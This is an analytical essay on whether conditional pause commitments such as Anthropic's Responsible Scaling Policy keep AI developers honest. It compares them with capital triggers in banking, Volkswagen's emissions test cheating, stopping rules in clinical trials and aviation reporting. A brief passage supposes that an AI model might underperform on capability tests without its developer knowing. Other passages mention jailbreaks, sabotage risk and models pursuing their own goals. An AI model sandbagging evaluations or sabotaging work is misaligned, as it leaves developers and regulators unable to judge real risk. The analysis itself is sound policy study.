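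The critics, though, noticed an amendment, which a company makes in public. When a model crosses a threshold in internal tests, outsiders don't find out unless someone reports it. Schelling wrote that pledging one's reputation works only if others can see both the original position and the outcome. Publishing a rule shows outsiders the original position, but they can't see the outcome without access to the results.

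Published rules can also draw criticism to the wrong companies. The commenter on Christiano's essay who had praised the testing method worried about giving companies an incentive to say and do as little as possible about safety, since critics have more to attack when a company publishes a detailed policy than when it publishes nothing. The commenter suggested that anyone criticising a company's policy should also name the prominent developers that had published none, and say that having no policy was worse.

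### Whether the prospect of a stop gets safeguards built

The best evidence here is Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse. He believes the company's models became more resistant to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses than they would have without something very like the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The work shows why a rule might be needed. Researchers first had to develop the filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. Engineers then had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and fast, and update them. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided whether to grant exemptions. Partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and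 their own views of what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved to coordinate the work.

This closely matches the invented case, in which the safeguards depend on departments that would rather do something else. But it is one insider's judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and there is no similar company to compare with. Karnofsky was arguing for ending the pause commitment, so he had little reason to flatter the old policy as a whole, though he did have a reason to credit public goals, since the new policy relies on them. He is also unsure whether this much resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort.

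Karnofsky's account of security is more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Some thought the standard required stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the data limits. He worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements as a result.

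For the higher thresholds, the policy largely failed to motivate staff. Karnofsky describes the ASL-4 goals as "daunting and abstract". Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky cites a paper in which the research institute RAND wrote that the highest level of security it described was not currently possible. He concludes that a forcing function needs an ambitious but achievable target, and compares it to a 5K race, which he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than the world record.

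The invented case shows roughly how achievable the target must be. Suppose the departments do the work but it may fail. Success is worth 80 to the company. Failure is worth 10, because the company pays for the work and then has to stop. Going on regardless is worth 60, so by its own reckoning the company gains from the rule only if the work is more than 71 per cent likely to succeed. But if the public puts the expected damage to everyone at 200 rather than 40, going on is worth −100, and the rule is better even if the work is sure to fail, provided that no rival would cause the same damage anyway.

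Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a stop made the work on jailbreaks succeed. He thinks it succeeded mostly because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Staff who miss them face embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training new models, and that how effective the Roadmap will be is an open question.

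His evidence therefore supports public, achievable targets more clearly than it supports hard stops. It can't separate their effects, because the people who worked on jailbreaks had a declared goal and also faced a possible halt if they missed it. The Roadmap offers a partial test, since it sets comparable goals with no halt attached. If Anthropic lets those goals slip, the old threat probably mattered more than Karnofsky thinks.

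### Agreement before anyone knows whom the rule will hurt

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what should happen if it does. Suppose one manager puts the chance of crossing a threshold at 5 per cent, and a stop would mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from promising to stop is then only 5 units. A more worried colleague puts the chance at 60 per cent, so her expected loss is 60 units, but she can sign the same promise because she thinks that continuing without safeguards would be worse.

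In 2023, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy argued for fixing the stopping rule in advance. He said that developers and governments give up possible future gains much more readily than present ones, and that the strictest conditions would apply only to later models. People who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could also accept the conditions, since they would expect no model ever to meet them. He regarded such policies as "pauses done right". Christiano likewise thought the basic idea should appeal to people with varied views about risk.

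This kind of agreement is easy to make because the signatories won't have to act on it for a long time. By the time of the rewrite, the higher thresholds might have been less than two years away, so having to pause was no longer a remote prospect. Because of time inconsistency, we would expect support to weaken at that point. The signatories have also only postponed some of their disagreements, including what evidence will count and when work may resume. A supporter of the 2023 open letter pointed out that a company that pauses until it considers its models safe will feel the same competitive pressure to resume as it felt not to pause. He wanted developers to prove safety to an outside body before resuming.

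Most people who defended conditional pause policies in 2023 hoped that early agreement would lead to regulation. Christiano thought a very good policy might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but he explained in the comments on his essay that he was assuming international regulation. Karnofsky now says that political will has fallen well short of what he hoped for. An Anthropic employee who had defended the policies wrote in 2026 that his case had depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Companies adopted conditional pauses partly because it was easy to agree to them early, but there is little sign that agreeing early made the conditions easier to keep.

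### Is a company that is free to continue more honest?

Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports than in its old assessments, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has drastic consequences. He says he would not have been excited to work on such reports under the old policy.

But a company without a pause commitment still has reasons to play down danger. If it reports that its model is highly dangerous, it may face new regulation, lawsuits, lost customers and resignations, and it will take the blame if something goes wrong. In the earlier model, dropping the stop lowers D, the cost of declaring, but not to zero. Anthropic's new policy also raises D slightly. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in the Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.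 It doesn't have to explain this if it rates the risk as low.

Dropping the stop can even make it more awkward for a company to disclose that its model is dangerous, because the company also has to admit that it is proceeding anyway. Managers might well avoid that announcement even if they would have been willing to disclose the danger along with a decision to stop.

Flexibility probably does reduce the pressure on a company that a long halt would hurt far more than anything else. How much it improves honesty depends on the people at the company. Karnofsky thinks a rigid rule distorts people's judgement at a company where many employees sincerely want to reduce risk. If a company adopted the commitment to look good, he thinks the rule does little and the company will abandon it as soon as it starts to hurt. But such a company won't write honest reports merely because it is free to continue.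 Karnofsky acknowledges that the new policy's text doesn't force a Risk Report to be good, and he relies on outsiders to compare different companies' reports.

Such comparisons can expose a thin report, but they are less likely to expose an overly favorable interpretation of data that nobody outside the company has seen. Catching that requires external review. Anthropic had begun external review for its current report but had committed to it only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky explains the delay by saying that reviewers would see highly sensitive information, that the company would have little recourse if they judged it unreasonably, and that it is hard to find reviewers with no ties to its staff. But without external review, outsiders have to trust the company's own interpretation of its results, as they did under the old rule.

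### Rules written too early

A rule fixed in advance also locks in any mistakes its writers made. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a double-edged sword because they make it harder to do the wrong thing if their writers foresaw the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if they did not.

His own change of mind about security is an example. In 2023 he promoted the protection of model weights. He still thinks it extremely important, but he is no longer sure that it deserves priority over other kinds of security, partly because he has learned how hard it is to keep weights from the strongest attackers. If Anthropic had followed the old policy to the end, it might have halted for years because it lacked protections that he, one of their leading advocates, had come to doubt were the best use of effort. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may also satisfy its wording but ignore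 its purpose, for example by choosing the easier of two readings of a security standard.

Tests also become outdated. A critic of the 2023 defences noted that new ways of eliciting abilities from models appear often and unpredictably. A company that faithfully followed an old testing procedure could therefore report that a dangerous model was safe.

Kydland and Prescott's argument does not solve this problem. They wanted economists to use a tested theory to compare rules before adopting one, and nobody had such a theory for AI pauses in 2023. But the lack of a theory is also a weak reason to prefer discretion. Kydland and Prescott thought that until economists understood the business cycle better, constant, predictable policies were safer than active intervention.

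Karnofsky presents the 2026 rewrite as learning from design flaws. His critics answer that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the promise to pause. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or given in to temptation, since it would prefer to go on in either case. One test is what the company knows now that it did not know when it made the promise. Karnofsky says he already thought then that protecting weights against states would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, and had expected people to "figure something out". He was surprised that people came to treat the policy as a hard promise that was very difficult to revise. The rewrite therefore owed something to experience, but he had foreseen one of the main obstacles from the start.

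A rule can leave room for learning and still resist temptation if changing it takes time. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* advises people to make "very specific delay rules", under which they must give notice before a relapse and may withdraw the notice. A developer could likewise announce that it intends to relax a pause condition and then wait before doing so. The wait would have to be much shorter than the two years that Kydland and Prescott proposed for economic policy, because models might cross the higher thresholds sooner than that, and a company with a two-year delay could be bound by a rule it already knew was wrong.

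## What have fixed triggers done to honest reporting in other industries?

AI developers have faced hard stops too rarely for anyone to know how much the threat of one distorts their test results. Banks, carmakers, drug companies and airlines have a longer record of working under fixed limits and reporting bad news. Banking offers the best evidence, because banks report figures every quarter and researchers can compare many of those figures with what happened afterwards.

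### Banks near a capital limit

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the 1980s American regulators let many failing savings institutions stay open, and taxpayers bore much of the cost. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act once a bank's capital falls below set ratios. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, lists the ratios.

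| Category | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of all assets (leverage ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised (meets all three) | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised (meets all three) | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised (misses any one) | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
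| Significantly undercapitalised (misses any one) | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and risk-weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

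A bank's reported capital depends on how it values its own loans. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and Tier 1 capital of 4.5, which gives it an adequate leverage ratio of 4.5 per cent. If it admits that a borrower will never repay a loan of 1, its capital falls to 3.5 and its assets to 99. The ratio drops to about 3.5 per cent, and the bank is undercapitalised. If it treats the loan as sound for another year, its reported ratio stays at 4.5 per cent and it still counts as adequately capitalised.

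The system looked successful at first. In 2007 GAO reported that the number of banks in the undercapitalised categories had fallen from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. It attributed the drop partly to the strong economy, and warned that capital is a lagging indicator of trouble.

The financial crisis proved the warning right. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below a trigger. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a trigger. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets at failed banks that had gone through the trigger process and 29.1 per cent at those that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO found that the triggers might have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

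GAO did not measure how much of the delay came from banks hiding losses, and a downturn that fast would have caught honest banks too. But other signs of trouble appeared long before capital fell. At the end of 2007, bad loans were 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 per cent at comparable healthy banks.

Regulators often did not act early, even when they were free to. Of the failed banks GAO checked, regulators had put more than four-fifths on a watch list within two years of failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet they often took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before the bank crossed a trigger or failed. Officials valued the triggers partly because a state regulator under pressure to keep a bank open could point to a legal procedure for closing it. They also said banks held extra capital to stay clear of the limits,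 which is the kind of early preparation that defenders of pause commitments hope for.

### How weak banks hide losses

In Japan in the 1990s, a bank could disguise a bad loan by lending the borrower enough to pay the interest. This kept the loan off the bank's list of problem loans and made the bank's capital look intact. *Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2003) matched firms on the Tokyo stock exchange with their lenders from 1993 to 1999. Firms with lower profits and less cash were more likely to receive additional loans. Banks within one percentage point of their required capital ratio were also more likely to increase lending, and those within two points somewhat more likely. A bank's share price, a rough guide to its real health, made no significant difference. Peek and Rosengren concluded that banks cared about appearing to have enough capital.

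Peek and Rosengren had weaker evidence that banks near the capital limit favoured the sickest firms more than other banks did. Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016) re-examined the version published in 2005 in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005) “Unnatural Selection”*, and concluded that banks moved lending from viable firms to unviable ones regardless of the bank's own condition. If so, Japanese banks in general were covering up bad loans, and the capital limit may explain little of it. Peek and Rosengren argue that banks could do this on a large scale only because the government, which wanted to avoid bailouts and company failures, went along with it.

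Portugal provides a cleaner test, because the limit rose suddenly for some banks and not for others. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority unexpectedly told large banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9 per cent by June 2012. *When losses turn into loans* (Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo, 2019) compares Portuguese banks that were well short of the new ratio with banks that the change barely affected.

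The researchers looked for hidden losses by checking how long banks said borrowers had been behind on their payments. Suppose a bank reports in May that a firm is one month late on a debt of €1 million. If the firm pays nothing, the bank should report the debt as two months late in June. If the bank still reported it as one month late, the researchers counted the million as underreported. Portuguese rules made banks set aside more money at set points as a loan became more overdue, and the underreporting clustered just before those points.

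Underreporting had been growing at both groups of banks since the debt crisis began. It rose sharply at the affected banks when the new requirement came out, then fell back after the deadline. These banks cut lending to most firms but lent more to struggling firms whose losses they had already underreported, because a bankruptcy would have forced the banks to admit the whole loss. In their published version, Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2023) calculate that the resulting waste of labour and capital explains about 22 per cent of Portugal's fall in productivity in 2012.

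The timing is hard to explain without the new limit, but the limit was not the only influence. The affected banks expected the government to cover any shortfall, which it did with €6 billion, so some of their lending may have been a gamble with public money. Blattner and colleagues also describe the underreporting as delay, and they caution against reading it as outright misreporting. In separate inspections, the authorities found almost €4 billion in losses that the largest banking groups had not recorded.

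Large banks also use their own models to estimate how much they could lose from trading. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies rules under which a bank estimates a loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The regulator multiplies a version of this figure by at least three to set the capital the bank must hold, so a low estimate saves the bank money. But trading losses soon show whether the estimate was too low. An accurate model should average 0.63 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the estimate, in a quarter of 63 trading days.

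Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what an accurate model would give, but the average was 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital was followed by 1.17 more breaches the next quarter, after controlling for the bank's usual record and conditions common to all banks in the quarter.

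To check whether weak banks simply had worse models, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no extra charge, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply between four breaches and five, but a bank above the threshold has less to lose from another breach than one below it, because it has already incurred much of the penalty.

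The capital charge therefore rewards a bank for understating its risk, while the penalty for breaches punishes it. That penalty can be weak. Suppose a bank with a true figure of 100 must hold 300 in capital. If it reports 70, it holds only 210. With normally distributed gains and losses, it would then have about 13 breaches a year, enough to raise the multiplier to its maximum of four. It would still hold only 280, less than if it had reported honestly, unless the regulator made it fix the model.

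Regulators can also compare several banks' estimates of the same risk. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* makes this comparison for syndicated loans, in which a group of banks lends jointly to one borrower. It reports that banks with less capital gave regulators lower risk estimates than other members of the same syndicate did. Their estimates were also less closely related to the loan's price, so they were less informative.

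### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Before a carmaker can sell a diesel car in the United States, it needs a certificate showing that the car meets the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams a mile. The carmaker runs the test itself, on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats only some of the tests.

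Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement that its engineers realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the coming emissions limit and attract enough customers. Instead, they used software that recognised the emissions test. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice, the software did this by tracking the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

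The deception came to light partly by luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable emissions equipment to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that two Volkswagens, which had passed when tested on rollers, had exceeded the limit on the road. The Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, had mostly met it.

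Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the update made little difference when California's regulator retested them. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its next diesels without an explanation. The risk of losing certification had given engineers a reason to cheat, and the same risk forced the company to admit it years later.

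In the earlier model's terms, the penalty F was enormous but the chance of discovery q looked small. The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 a car, and the EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars. Volkswagen eventually paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, besides the cost of buying back cars. The threat of such penalties did not deter the company during the six or so years it sold the cars. A routine road test would probably have been a stronger deterrent than a larger fine.

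Carmakers could also game the test in less blatant ways. In 2014 the same council published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. Tuning a car to the laboratory test could produce much of that excess, and European rules allowed makers to weaken the emission controls when this protected the engine. Since 2017 Europe has required new types of car to pass a road test as well, at first allowing emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

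### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with similar patients who do not. Researchers want to stop early if the treatment is clearly better or clearly harmful. But if they check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as a difference looks significant, they are more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Under the usual standard, a treatment with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to have one if researchers check the data once, and about a 13 per cent chance if they check four times at equal intervals.

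Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary before the data come in. The best-known design, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial near the start, and less as results from more patients come in. With four looks at the data, it keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. Here is the boundary for an invented trial with up to 400 patients in each group.

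| Look | Patients in each group | z needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.02 |

The statistic z measures how large a difference is compared with what chance would usually produce. For death rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups of n patients, with an overall death rate p, it is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose that by the second look 50 of 200 patients have died on the old treatment and 30 of 200 on the new one. The rates are 25 and 15 per cent, the overall rate is 20 per cent, and z is 0.10 / 0.04, or 2.5. In a trial with a single look, anything above 1.96 would count as significant. Here the boundary is 2.86, so the trial goes on. By the third look, 75 of 300 patients have died on the old treatment and 48 of 300 on the new one. The gap between the rates has narrowed slightly, to 9 percentage points, but z is now 2.73, above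 the third boundary of 2.34, so the trial stops.

In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee applies the stopping boundary. The committee sees the results for each group, but the company paying for the trial and the doctors treating the patients normally do not, so they cannot slant the comparison. The committee usually only recommends stopping, and it can also weigh side effects and evidence from other trials, so the boundary is less automatic than a hard stop.

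When a treatment is doing well, its maker often wants to stop the trial early and start selling it, so the stopping boundary mainly guards against stopping too soon. An AI developer is tempted to keep going, so trials that stop for harm are a closer match. In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that 56 of 730 patients taking either of two heart drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on a placebo, and the trial stopped giving those drugs. Doctors had prescribed them widely in the belief that they saved lives, and few would have suspected otherwise without a comparison group.

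Stopping a trial early leaves less information about side effects and long-term results. It also tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had run to completion on the same questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials show that a treatment cuts deaths by 20 per cent, a trial that stopped early would typically show a cut of about 43 per cent. Some statisticians replied that this comparison overstates the bias, because trials with the most favourable chance results stop early and so are missing from the completed group.

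### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood how low they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't suspend licences, has collected the reports since 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake has ten days to send in a report. NASA staff tear off the strip with the person's name, return it as a receipt, and remove identifying details before they share the report.

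If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, the person can show the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension. The protection covers only inadvertent mistakes, excludes crimes and accidents, and is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. This is close to the reduced penalty for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

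NASA has received around two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes on these terms. The total doesn't measure how many mistakes they still keep to themselves or how many crashes the programme has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved.

Better evidence of why people report comes from the 1980s, when the FAA introduced software that automatically flagged aircraft flying too close together. Michal Tamuz, who studies how organisations learn from near misses, found that reports to NASA then increased. A controller or pilot whose mistake the FAA would probably discover anyway had more to gain from the receipt, which gave limited immunity.

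Immunity for individuals did not make Boeing candid with the FAA. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator training, and a full account of the software might have led the agency to require it. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. A jury later acquitted the one Boeing pilot who stood trial.

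### The four fields side by side

| Field | Who measures | Who declares | How sudden the consequence is | How likely discovery is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | The bank values its own loans, and examiners check some of them | The regulator, largely from the bank's figures | Restrictions tighten in steps, ending in closure | High if the bank fails, but often too late |
| Car emissions | The maker, on a standard laboratory test | The regulator, by granting or refusing a certificate | All at once, since the car cannot go on sale | Low until someone measured cars on the road |
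| Clinical trials | Doctors record results, and independent statisticians often compare the groups | An independent committee advises, and the sponsor usually decides | Treatment can stop within days, on terms agreed beforehand | High during the trial, because the committee sees the comparison |
| Aviation reporting | The person who made the mistake, sometimes alongside automatic records | The same person | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes | Varies, and rose with automatic monitoring |

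These fields differ in too many ways for the table to prove what causes honest reporting, and only the banking studies come close to isolating the effect of a limit. But the worst concealment occurred where the company that stood to lose also did the measuring. In clinical trials, someone other than the company makes the comparison, while aviation reporting reduces the penalty for admitting a problem.

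Spreading the consequence over several steps did not by itself remove the temptation to misreport. The Portuguese rules on overdue loans had many small steps, and banks underreported just before them, generally by more where the next step was larger. But a bank that underreports to avoid a small step conceals less than a carmaker that has to hide the true emissions of every diesel it sells.

### Where AI differs

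Two competent laboratories that measure a car's exhaust on the same drive should get nearly the same number of grams. There is no equivalent unit for how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. The closest comparison is the value of a doubtful loan, which also depends on judgement, and most of the evidence of hiding in banking concerns such judgements. But a borrower eventually repays or defaults, whereas experts may still disagree about a model long after its release.

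A bank can also check its trading model's predictions against actual losses every working day, so a year of results is enough to expose a serious understatement of risk. Capability thresholds concern disasters that may never happen even if the danger is real. If a developer understates the risk from ten models and no catastrophe follows, neither the developer nor its critics have learned much about whether its estimates were honest.

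Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected the test, but an AI model might underperform, as in Mohseni's game, without its developer knowing.

The developer also runs most of the tests. The West Virginia engineers could test cars already on the road without asking Volkswagen, but outsiders generally need an AI developer's permission to test a model without its safeguards or one that the company uses only internally.

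## What became of the stopping conditions AI developers wrote for themselves?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest of these documents to follow because the company publishes each version with a log of changes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and removed the promise to stop in the fifth.

### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

The wording of the pledge barely changed at first. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it reaffirmed "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", but it changed how it would decide whether a model needed those safeguards.

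Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board approved particular tests in advance. From October 2024, staff instead had to make a case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the rule that tests should trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt only further testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

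Anthropic had practical reasons for these changes. Its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. Requiring a case for safety is also stricter than a fixed test in one respect, because doubt counts against the company. But outsiders can check whether a model failed a named test much more easily than they can judge whether an argument was good enough. Christiano had praised the first policy for specifying the results that would trigger safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that feature after about a year.

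In the same update, Anthropic admitted some lapses under the first policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain were not designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses created no more than minimal risk. It made these admissions while the pause pledge was still in force, but none of them threatened to trigger a pause.

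Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one, saying that thresholds do not fall into neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Later that month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

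The May change matters because a company can avoid a stop either by finding that its model is below the threshold or by lowering the standard its safeguards must meet. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the month when the company had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

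By early 2026 the threshold for AI research had also become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

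This looks like the grey zone again. The company could do much of the required work without declaring anything, so it had little to gain from a slanted finding. It abolished the threshold two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. An earlier version had a section on how Anthropic would "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 had no such section and no general promise to stop. Anthropic also removed the list of safeguards for levels well beyond current models, which it now considered too rigid.

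The introduction gives one reason for the change, a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The introduction does not include Karnofsky's argument that the threat of a stop distorts a company's assessments.

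Anthropic then divided its old commitments into those it would keep whatever its rivals did and those it turned into recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold in version 3.0 | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends that every developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
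| Helping better-equipped groups to make new types of weapon | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same, even against well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| AI systems trusted and capable enough to commit serious sabotage | Describe their abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
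| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models for bad tendencies, and publish reports that outsiders review | Neither users backed by leading states, nor malicious staff, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

The first row shows the minimum: Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had, and it promised to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 safeguards. The two columns differ in the lower rows. For the second and fourth thresholds, Anthropic thinks adequate protection would probably require security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which aims to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but it no longer promises to reach that level by itself.

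According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts with more modest ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even the commitments in the middle column.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all its public models and any internal models it thinks pose significant additional risks. Each report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them merely because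 it has missed them.

The early record on the Roadmap is good but limited. By 2 April Anthropic had launched its security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention, two goals that were not very demanding. A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set this goal in February. It met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. In an update on 19 October it said it had compared an automated system with the outsiders' findings on its biological weapons filters.

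So staff can meet a difficult public goal without the threat of a halt, as Karnofsky predicted. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and getting better at finding jailbreaks does not require it to give up a product or a training run. A goal that required such a sacrifice would better test whether the Roadmap can replace the old threat of a halt.

### When Anthropic still says it would delay

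Version 3.0 contains two conditions under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment. Both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying.

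Neither condition applies if two companies are close together and one has poor safeguards, which is the situation that Anthropic expects and that prompted the rewrite. The promise to delay now covers the circumstances in which delaying would set the company back least. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon no longer triggers a delay under either condition, unless it is also highly capable at AI research.

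The burden of proof has moved as well. Under the 2025 policy, doubt about a model counted against Anthropic. Now a delay requires clear evidence about rivals, which companies seldom have about each other's unreleased models. If Anthropic thought there was a 70 per cent chance that it led by a wide margin, most people would not call that clear evidence, so the company could carry on.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
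|---|---|---|
| What brings a stop | A threshold that Anthropic cannot rule out, without the safeguards it requires | A highly capable model, combined with either a clear lead or competitors that all have strong safety measures |
| What stops | Training and deployment | Development and deployment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risk from rivals |
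| What lets the company go on | A competitor about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Losing the lead, or catching up with competitors' precautions |

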